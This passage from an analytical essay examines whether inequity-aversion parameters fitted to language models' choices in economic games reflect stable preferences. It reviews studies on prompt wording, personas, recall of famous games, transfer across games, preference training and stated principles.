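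The other masks have the same problem and some of their own. In the foreign-exchange version, a trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount. In the rent versions, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, but a tenant who refuses has to find a replacement and leave, so the value of refusing depends on what other homes are available. One rent prompt, written from the tenant's side, has the model estimate how large a reduction the landlord is likely to offer. That is a forecast about someone else, so it doesn't measure the model's own α or β.

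All the other masked prompts ask for advice, so the adviser version of the ordinary game is the closest comparison. Cook and colleagues give regressions for five models, which imply the following offers for small amounts:

| Model | Ordinary game, adviser | Yen sale | Two rent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 29% | 6% and 23% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 51% | 7% and 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 14% | 21% in both |
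| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 36% | 13% | 24% and 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 12% in both |

Masking lowered most of these offers, as Cook and colleagues say, but Gemma 3's rose in the rent versions. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. Scout usually offered nearly half, but it had already fallen to 2 per cent as an adviser in the ordinary game, so the currency wording may have had less effect than a comparison with its usual offer suggests.

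Cook and colleagues designed the masks to increase the social distance between the two people, which makes human dictators less generous. The yen sale directly tests the effect of social distance, because the buyer is a best friend in one version and an acquaintance in the other. The discount differed between versions by about 2 points or less in every model, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

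Phi 4 gave the strangest answer, recommending a price of about $490 for $1,000 worth of yen, whether the buyer was a friend or an acquaintance. No value of the guilt parameter would justify this price, because it leaves the seller far worse off than the buyer. The prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1, so Phi 4 may have defaulted to the middle of the range, although its lower answers about rent show that it didn't always do so.

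### Personas and personality descriptions

A persona goes beyond framing in the strict sense because it changes who is deciding. Cook and colleagues' personas strongly affected Gemma 3's gifts in the dictator game but had little effect on other models. Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45 per cent when it answered as an accountant, but justified the offer in an accountant's language.

Gemma 3's gifts also depended on where the persona appeared. Cook and colleagues put it either in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. Moving it changed Gemma 3's average gift by about 18 percentage points, and no other model's by more than 3. The persona's position carries no information about the payoffs or the person described. An estimate of Gemma 3's guilt made with the persona in one place would poorly predict its gifts with the same persona in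 the other.

In the ultimatum game that Ferraz and colleagues ran, personality descriptions affected proposers much more than responders. The wording of the descriptions may explain much of the difference. The least selfish description includes the sentence "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain". This is close to an instruction to split equally for a proposer choosing between an equal split and €32 for itself, but it could support a responder either refusing an unfair €8 or accepting it to avoid conflict.

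As proposers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always offered an equal split at the two least selfish levels of description and never did at the other three. These answers show no gradual change in β, but because only two offers were possible, a gradual change could also produce an abrupt switch when β crossed a cut-off.

Ferraz and colleagues then wrote stronger descriptions that told five of the open models what each personality implied for the choice. These described the unselfish responder as feeling compelled to punish greed and the selfish one as believing that €8 was better than nothing. The stronger descriptions reversed the correlation between selfishness and acceptance in these models, from −0.29 to +0.46. The original correlation was close to the human one of −0.31, which means that more selfish people refuse unfair offers more often.

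Personality prompts are useful for controlling a model, but they are a poor way to measure its inequity aversion, because when a prompt describes how the player feels about fairness, the resulting α and β mostly reflect the prompt. Vaguer instructions can also affect offers. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, just repeating a request to answer like a human changed some models' offers by 20 points or more.

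### Neutral rewordings

A fairer test changes only phrases that should make no difference. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Benevolent Dictators?*, 2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and gave each version to eight models ten times. Most models usually split the money equally. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything else. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini varied much more, as did Mixtral to a lesser extent.

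Gemini was far more generous when the prompt called the money "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", although the currency, payoffs and rules were the same. It also gave away more as the amounts grew, while people tend to give less.

Einwiller and colleagues also tried eight system messages. Short ones, such as a statement that the model is a helpful assistant, usually had little effect. Long ones taken from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models more generous, and some gave away most of the money. The paper lists Llama 3 both among the models that changed and among those that did not.

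The extreme gifts also need checking. Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answer into the two amounts. If a model sometimes confused the share it kept with the share it gave, a selfish answer would enter the data as a generous one.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested whether a regression fitted to some wordings of a game predicts a model's choices under other wordings. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games and varied the sums of money within each description. For each game and model, they used some of the descriptions to fit a regression that predicted the model's choice from the payoffs alone. They then applied it to a description they had left out and compared it with a regression fitted to that description.

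They measured the disagreement between the two fits by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 means that no way of scoring the predictions between 0 and 1 could give the two fits average scores more than 0.5 apart. The averages for four general-purpose models were:

| Task | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.05 |
| Guessing game and two-by-two games | About 0.20 each |
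| Public-good game | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.48 |
| Dictator game | 0.53 |
| Trust game | 0.53 |

Fits carried over well in tasks about risk but badly in tasks about sharing, which is a serious problem for anyone who estimates α and β from one prompt. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the average distance across all the games but increased the distance by about a fifth in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model follow a description's story about fairness more closely.

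The distances do not measure how far the offers moved. If one fit always predicts an offer of 40 per cent and the other always predicts 42, the distance can be as high as 1, as long as the analysis counts 40 and 42 as different predictions. Another of their measures makes wording look less important. Adding the description to a regression on the payoffs raised the share of variation it explained by an average of 7.6 percentage points when the models answered directly and 3.4 points when they reasoned first. These averages cover all the games, including those in which wording hardly mattered.

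Bin Tareaf distinguished changes in form, such as the layout of a persona or the order of two actions, from changes in content, such as moral language, a new persona or a request to reason step by step. In the three games where he could run statistical tests, form made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons and content in 56 of 111. The effects of form were few but could be very large. For example, reversing the order of the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

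Some wording effects seem unrelated to fairness. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examined how strongly models keep to an answer pre-filled in the prompt. One wording weakened this tendency both when the pre-filled answer was the best one for the group and when it was to abstain. If the wording had changed the models' concern for others, it should have made one of those answers more attractive and the other less.

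### Rewordings that changed little

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play a public-good game for 15 rounds. Players could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. The researchers then repeated the game but described it as a community project in which members make investments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average under the original wording and 18.8 under the new one. o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, contributed much less than Llama under both wordings.

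Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models' strategies matter more than the phrasing. This is reasonable for Llama, although a model that already contributes 94 per cent has little room to increase. It is doubtful for o1-mini, because the share of its decisions that contributed 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69 to 46 per cent. The new wording was run only once, so we can't tell whether the fall was due to chance. The story also wasn't neutral, since it told players that "your success and earnings depend on how well your group collaborates".

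*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) provides a better null result for the ultimatum game. Two paraphrases of the prompt and a version with the persona written in the players' own script produced no systematic change. However, acceptance rates were lower when the models played in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and opening offers were lowest in Punjabi. A model's estimates can therefore be stable across paraphrases in one language and still differ in another language.

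### Recognising a famous game

Describing the game in familiar terms may lead a model to repeat a known result. Cook and colleagues report that their masks worked at least partly by steering the models' reasoning away from the academic literature on dictator and ultimatum games. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly suggests that models show consistent effects of emotion in the ultimatum game because those effects appear so often in their training data. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested recall separately.

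If models repeat known answers to games they recognise, they should offer 40 or 50 per cent in the ultimatum game, the familiar human result, and defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the textbook answer. The results in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) fit the prediction for the prisoner's dilemma. Adding numerical payoffs to realistic stories made models more self-interested, and most models defected in 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story. But removing the story also removes the people whom defection would hurt, so models might defect without recalling the textbook answer.

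Bin Tareaf's clearest example of recall is Qwen3-32B as a responder. It had no acceptance threshold in the ordinary ultimatum game. When it got 40 points out of 100 for refusing, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it more. Bin Tareaf interprets this as the model recalling the human threshold of about a third from published experiments.

A Fehr-Schmidt responder could make the same choices without recalling anything. If refusal leaves the proposer with nothing, a responder who refuses is ahead by 40 points and has a utility of 40 − 40β. A responder with no envy and a β between 0.18 and 0.25 therefore refuses 30 and accepts 33. An envy parameter of zero would also explain why the model had no threshold in the ordinary game. Recall explains that less well, because a remembered threshold should appear in the familiar version.

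### How to tell the explanations apart

Different wording could change how much weight a model gives to the other player's payoff. It could also lead the model to respond as if it were playing a different game, in which the money belongs to someone else or refusing has different consequences. Or it could remove the cue that makes the model repeat the results of a known experiment.

The payment for refusing offers a way to separate recall from a preference. These are the lowest acceptable offers out of 100 that each would predict:

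| Payment for refusing | Own points only | α = 0, β = 0.2 | Recalled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | About 33 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | About 33 |
| 40 | 40 | 32 | About 33 |

A payment of 20 distinguishes guilt from recall, while a payment of 40 hardly does. An experimenter could run all three under the ordinary description and under one that disguises the game. If the model is recalling a threshold, that threshold should stay near 33 under the ordinary description and disappear under the disguised one. If the wording changes the preference itself, the threshold should follow the payment under both descriptions, but the fitted values of α and β should differ between them.

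A prompt that disguises the game has to preserve both players' payoffs. For the dictator game, the prompt could describe two empty accounts and a bonus that belongs to neither, so that neither person starts with money or a home. The manager of one account would decide how to divide the bonus. For the ultimatum game, the manager of the other account could then cancel it.

Before comparing choices, the experimenter should ask the model, in separate conversations, what each player would receive after every possible decision and, for proposers, how likely the other player is to refuse each offer. A market description could change that forecast of refusals without changing β. If the answers differ between descriptions, the prompts can state the correct payoffs and acceptance rates. If a difference in offers then disappears, it came from a different understanding of the game.

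## Whether the estimates predict what a model does elsewhere

A fitted β of 0.6 shows that a model cares about what others get only if four premises hold. The model's choices must be consistent enough for some utility function to describe them, and they must identify the function's parameters. The parameters must stay roughly the same when an experimenter rewords the game. They must also predict what the model does in other settings, since a preference that appears in only one task is hard to distinguish from a habit. The published fits already have problems with the first three premises. A model that satisfied all three could still fail the fourth, for example by always giving half in dictator games but pushing for the best possible price in a sale.

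### From choice lists to social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tested the fourth premise most directly, on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. They first gave each model 15 choice tests, most of them standard in research on people, in which it divided tokens between itself and either a passive recipient or an environmental cause. The models then played three social dilemmas for one to five rounds: a public-good game; a collective-risk game, in which players paid to avoid a possible loss; and a common-pool game, in which they drew on a resource that could run out.

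The researchers fitted one utility function to both sets of choices. It has a weight for money, a weight for the gap between the players and a weight for the environment, plus an altruism share, a, which is the part of the money weight that goes to the partner. If r is the gap weight divided by the money weight, and the environment is left out, the function is the Fehr-Schmidt function with

α = r − a and β = r + a

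In the choice tests, a was about one-half and r was near zero for all three models, which converts to a β of about 0.5 and an α of about −0.5. The models gave about equal weight to a token for the other person and a token for themselves. In the games, a, r, α and β were all close to zero.

The two sets of values predict opposite behaviour. Suppose that for each token a model contributes to the public good, it gets back 0.6, a net loss of 0.4, and its partner gets 0.8. A model with the first set of values should contribute everything, and one with the second set should contribute nothing.

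Abels and colleagues then used only the choice tests to predict play in the final round of each game. Every model earned more in every game than predicted. The predictions were furthest off for Muse and Qwen in the public-good game, where they implied fairly balanced payoffs but the models kept most of the money. The predictions for Gemma were off in the same direction, but by less.

Short-sightedness can't explain the result, because a final round has no future to plan for. The models also didn't need to guess what their partner would do, because it was a script whose rule the prompt disclosed. But each game was described in only one way, and wording alone can change a model's choices. The gap might therefore come from the wording of the prompts rather than the move to a strategic setting, so the experiment can't separate a failure of the third premise from a failure of the fourth.

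Fits carried over better from one game to another. The altruism share was near zero in all three games, although the environmental weight was higher in the collective-risk game than in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 23 sets of instructions about what to value, fitted a model's choices in one game, and used the fit to predict its choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner given the instructions.

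That result is weaker evidence for a value than it looks, because the prompts for both games contained the same instructions, and the instructions may be what carried over. The researchers also transferred the parameters for noise, planning and repeating earlier actions, which may explain some of the accuracy.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a score for how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's. In the usual test, a person makes six choices, each from nine divisions of points. The score is an angle:

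arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

The score is 45 degrees when the two averages are equal and above 50. Someone who always takes the most for themselves, and breaks the one tie in the other person's favour, scores about 8 degrees. Someone who always picks the most equal division scores about 37, and someone who always picks the largest total scores between 37 and 53, depending on how they break a tie. A high score can come from a dislike of inequality or from a wish to create more money, so the score is not an estimate of β.

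*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, with the nine options listed in the usual order and in reverse. Reversing the order lowered the score on average, and clearly lowered it for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, but raised it for GPT-5.4.

They also varied whether the model chose for itself, as a participant, or predicted what a participant would choose. Scores tended to be lower when the models chose for themselves. GPT-5.4 changed most. With the options in the usual order, it scored as self-interested when choosing for itself and as prosocial when predicting someone else. A difference between choosing and predicting is reasonable, since most people would not expect others to choose exactly as they do, but there is no similar justification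 for scores that change with the order of the options.

The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever ends the game takes three-quarters of the pot. If both players pass until the end, they get nothing in one version and 140 points each in the other. People with higher orientation scores tend to pass more. In the models, Saponara and colleagues detected no link between the score and when the game ended.

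This null result has two weaknesses. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, whereas about 0.15 is enough with the 164 people who played the first version. Three of the models also passed a comprehension test of the game less than 23 per cent of the time, and a model that misreads the payoffs could have a stable preference that its play doesn't reflect.

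The score did affect play when the researchers imposed it. They showed each model the six choices of a real person, told it that these were its own preferences and that it must act on them, and repeated this for 56 different profiles. At the third turn of the version with an equal ending, their regression implies that the chance of ending the game fell from 70 per cent at a score of 8 degrees to 35 per cent at 37 degrees. Imposing human scores also cut the models' average error against the human results by 25 per cent in one version and 36 per cent in the other. Even so, in the version that ends with nothing, six of the eight models played less like people than a player who tossed a coin at each turn.

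So the models can roughly reproduce how a prosocial or selfish person would play. Saponara and colleagues conclude that this ability is enough for simulating people and doesn't require the model to have stable preferences of its own. To learn a model's own values, a researcher has to measure them without specifying them in the prompt, and the measurement made that way failed to predict play.

### GPT-4o in three games

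A fit to several games at once is another way to look for a common preference. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o play a prisoner's dilemma with moves in turn, a trust game and a small ultimatum game. In the trust game, one player can invest money that then grows, and the other can return some of it or keep everything. The ultimatum proposer chose between 50 points each and an unequal split, and a refusal left both players with 10. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the researchers ran each set 50 times. They compared the results with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment:

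| Decision | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Return money in the trust game | 33% | 95% |
| Offer an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

They also asked GPT-4o what it expected the other player to do, a question most studies of language models leave out. People expected others to behave much as they did themselves, but GPT-4o accepted 92 per cent of unequal splits and expected others to accept 63 per cent.

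Lu and colleagues used the actions and beliefs together to estimate an α of 0.04 and a β of 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. Their function also includes a parameter κ, the weight a player puts on what they would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. They estimated κ at 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.10 for people.

The ultimatum offers contribute little to that β. Given the acceptance rates GPT-4o expected on average, a selfish proposer would have offered the equal split in three of the six ultimatum games, and a proposer with a β of 0.09 would have done so in the other three. The high estimate comes mainly from GPT-4o's choices as second mover in the other games. In the most tempting prisoner's dilemma, for example, it answered cooperation with cooperation 90 per cent of the time, taking 45 points instead of 90. That choice requires a β above 0.56 if κ is ignored.

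The fit used all three games, so none was left to test it, but other experiments can serve as a rough test. A β of 0.61 predicts an equal split in every dictator and ultimatum game. GPT-4o always gave half in Wang and colleagues' dictator game, as predicted, but offered only 28 to 37 per cent on average in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games. However, the instructions for those ultimatum games also recommended low offers.

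Lu and colleagues rewrote the original instructions for people in a format that was easier for a model to read, and this changed one of GPT-4o's decisions almost completely. After the other player had defected, GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time with the original text and 2 per cent of the time with the rewritten text. Most of its other choices were similar under both prompts, and the researchers describe the patterns as qualitatively similar.

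No single α could explain the answers to the original prompt, which were not fitted separately. Cooperating after a defection costs money and leaves the player further behind, so it makes sense only if α is negative. With one set of payoffs, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection every time, which requires an α below −0.25. Yet under the same prompt it rejected an offer of 15 points out of 100 in 46 per cent of runs, which requires an α above 0.07. GPT-4o may have misread which decision the original instructions referred to, in which case an estimate from that prompt would reflect the misreading.

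Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were far more consistent. They almost never cooperated, invested, returned money or offered an equal split, and they accepted every unequal split. Setting α and β to zero, which describes no concern for the other player, predicts nearly all of this behavior in all three games. This is the best example of one pair of parameters working across games.

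### Training towards chosen preferences

Researchers who train a chosen preference into a model know what the later estimates should be. Lu and colleagues did this with two copies of GPT-4o. They trained each on 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma, one copy with solutions for a purely self-interested player and the other with solutions for a "moral" player with κ = 0.5. Both α and β were zero for both players.

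| | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested version, estimate | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral version, target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moral version, estimate | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Training lowered β in both versions and brought κ close to its target in the moral version. But the self-interested version became selfish mostly in the game it had practised. It never cooperated as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it returned money in the trust game 55 per cent of the time, which a selfish player would never do.

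As an ultimatum responder, the trained model refused 15 points out of 100 every time, even though refusing left it with only 10. The untrained model had refused about half the time. The trained model also refused 25 points in 76 per cent of runs, which requires an α above 0.3. Its fitted α of −0.03 describes its play in neither game, because the fit averages these refusals with its choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated as first mover and so often risked falling behind.

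Lu and colleagues also tested the trained versions outside these games. In one test, they asked the model to imagine riding in a self-driving car with a relative or a coworker, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy a car that always protects its passengers and one that saves the most lives. The self-interested version rated the passenger-protecting car at 0 with a relative aboard and about 1 with a coworker. It rated the car that saves the most lives at 20 with a relative and 87.5 with a coworker. The researchers attribute the lower rating with a relative to self-interest, but a self-interested passenger should want the car that protects passengers, which this version rated near 0.

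In the other test, two copies of a model set prices for competing firms. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, untrained GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the self-interested version 1.73 and the moral version 1.64. Untrained GPT-4o, which had the highest β, thus charged customers the most. This may be consistent with concern for the other player, since high prices also help the rival firm, but β does not specify who counts as the other player, and in this test the buyers did not. Each average comes from only three runs, and changing the prompt to stress competition lowered prices by 0.20 to 0.31, at least as much as the largest difference between the versions.

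The results show that a model can reproduce the intended choices in one setting without acting on the same preference in another. They don't rule out training a preference that carries over, because the researchers used few examples, all from one game, and a broader set might do better.

### Stated principles

Asking a model directly what it values may not avoid these problems, because its answers can differ from its choices in specific cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether they agreed with general principles, such as paying employees by how much they contribute, and then posed specific cases. For each principle, they compared how often a model endorsed it in general with how often it chose the matching option in the cases. The average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet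 because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

Fairness had the smallest difference of the five categories for both models, at 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini. GPT-4.1's difference for reciprocity was 0.62. The fairness result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to measure fairness by asking models about it, though the category had only five general questions.

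The differences probably overstate how inconsistent the models are. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five. Those answers are compatible, since the second case kills two people instead of one. When asked to explain why someone who contributed less wanted equal bonuses, the model attributed it to greed if the person was a colleague, and to the difficulty of measuring performance if the person was "you". That is a bias in judging motives, and it doesn't show that the model's view of fair pay changed.

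The specific cases were also hypothetical questions, so Gu and colleagues compared one kind of answer with another. Even a perfect match would not show whether the model divides money the same way when it acts on someone's behalf.

### Usefulness under one prompt

An estimated parameter may be useful even if it does not describe a value the model holds. A company that always runs the same model with the same bargaining prompt does not need to know what the model would do in a trust game. Lu and colleagues similarly describe their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour, not a recovery of the model's true preferences. Abels and colleagues provide some evidence that estimates can be useful within a single game, since their fits predicted choices in new scenarios better than a perfect planner following the instructions did.

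This is a good defence of fitting the function, provided that the company fits it to choices made under its own prompt, tests it on choices it held back, and repeats both steps when the model changes. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn of the centipede game with the equal ending, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, chose to end the game at every turn from the third on. At the last turn, ending the game gives the player 180 points and the other player 60, while passing gives each of them 140, so GPT-5.1's choice implies a β above one-third and GPT-5.4's implies a β below it.

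However, accepting this defence means giving up the original claim, because if α and β apply only under one prompt, they don't measure how much the model cares about others. The company could then record which offers the model makes and accepts instead of estimating the two parameters. Estimating them is useful only if they predict the model's choices for payoffs that the records don't cover.

### The comparison with people

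Blanco and colleagues measured the same people in several games and found that human parameters also transfer poorly from one game to another. It would be unfair to expect more consistency from a model than from people. Most people would still say that humans have values, so a failed prediction doesn't by itself prove that a model has none.

But orientation scores do predict passing in the centipede game among people, and Abels and colleagues note that researchers trust such tests because they are reliable and predict behaviour when real money is at stake. We also have evidence about people from outside the laboratory, such as what they give up for their families or for strangers. A poor result in one game has to be weighed against all this evidence.

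For language models, the fit is often the only evidence for a value, so a failed prediction weakens the case much more than it would for people. The human results are a reason to be cautious about what α and β measure in anyone, but they can't make up for missing evidence about a model.
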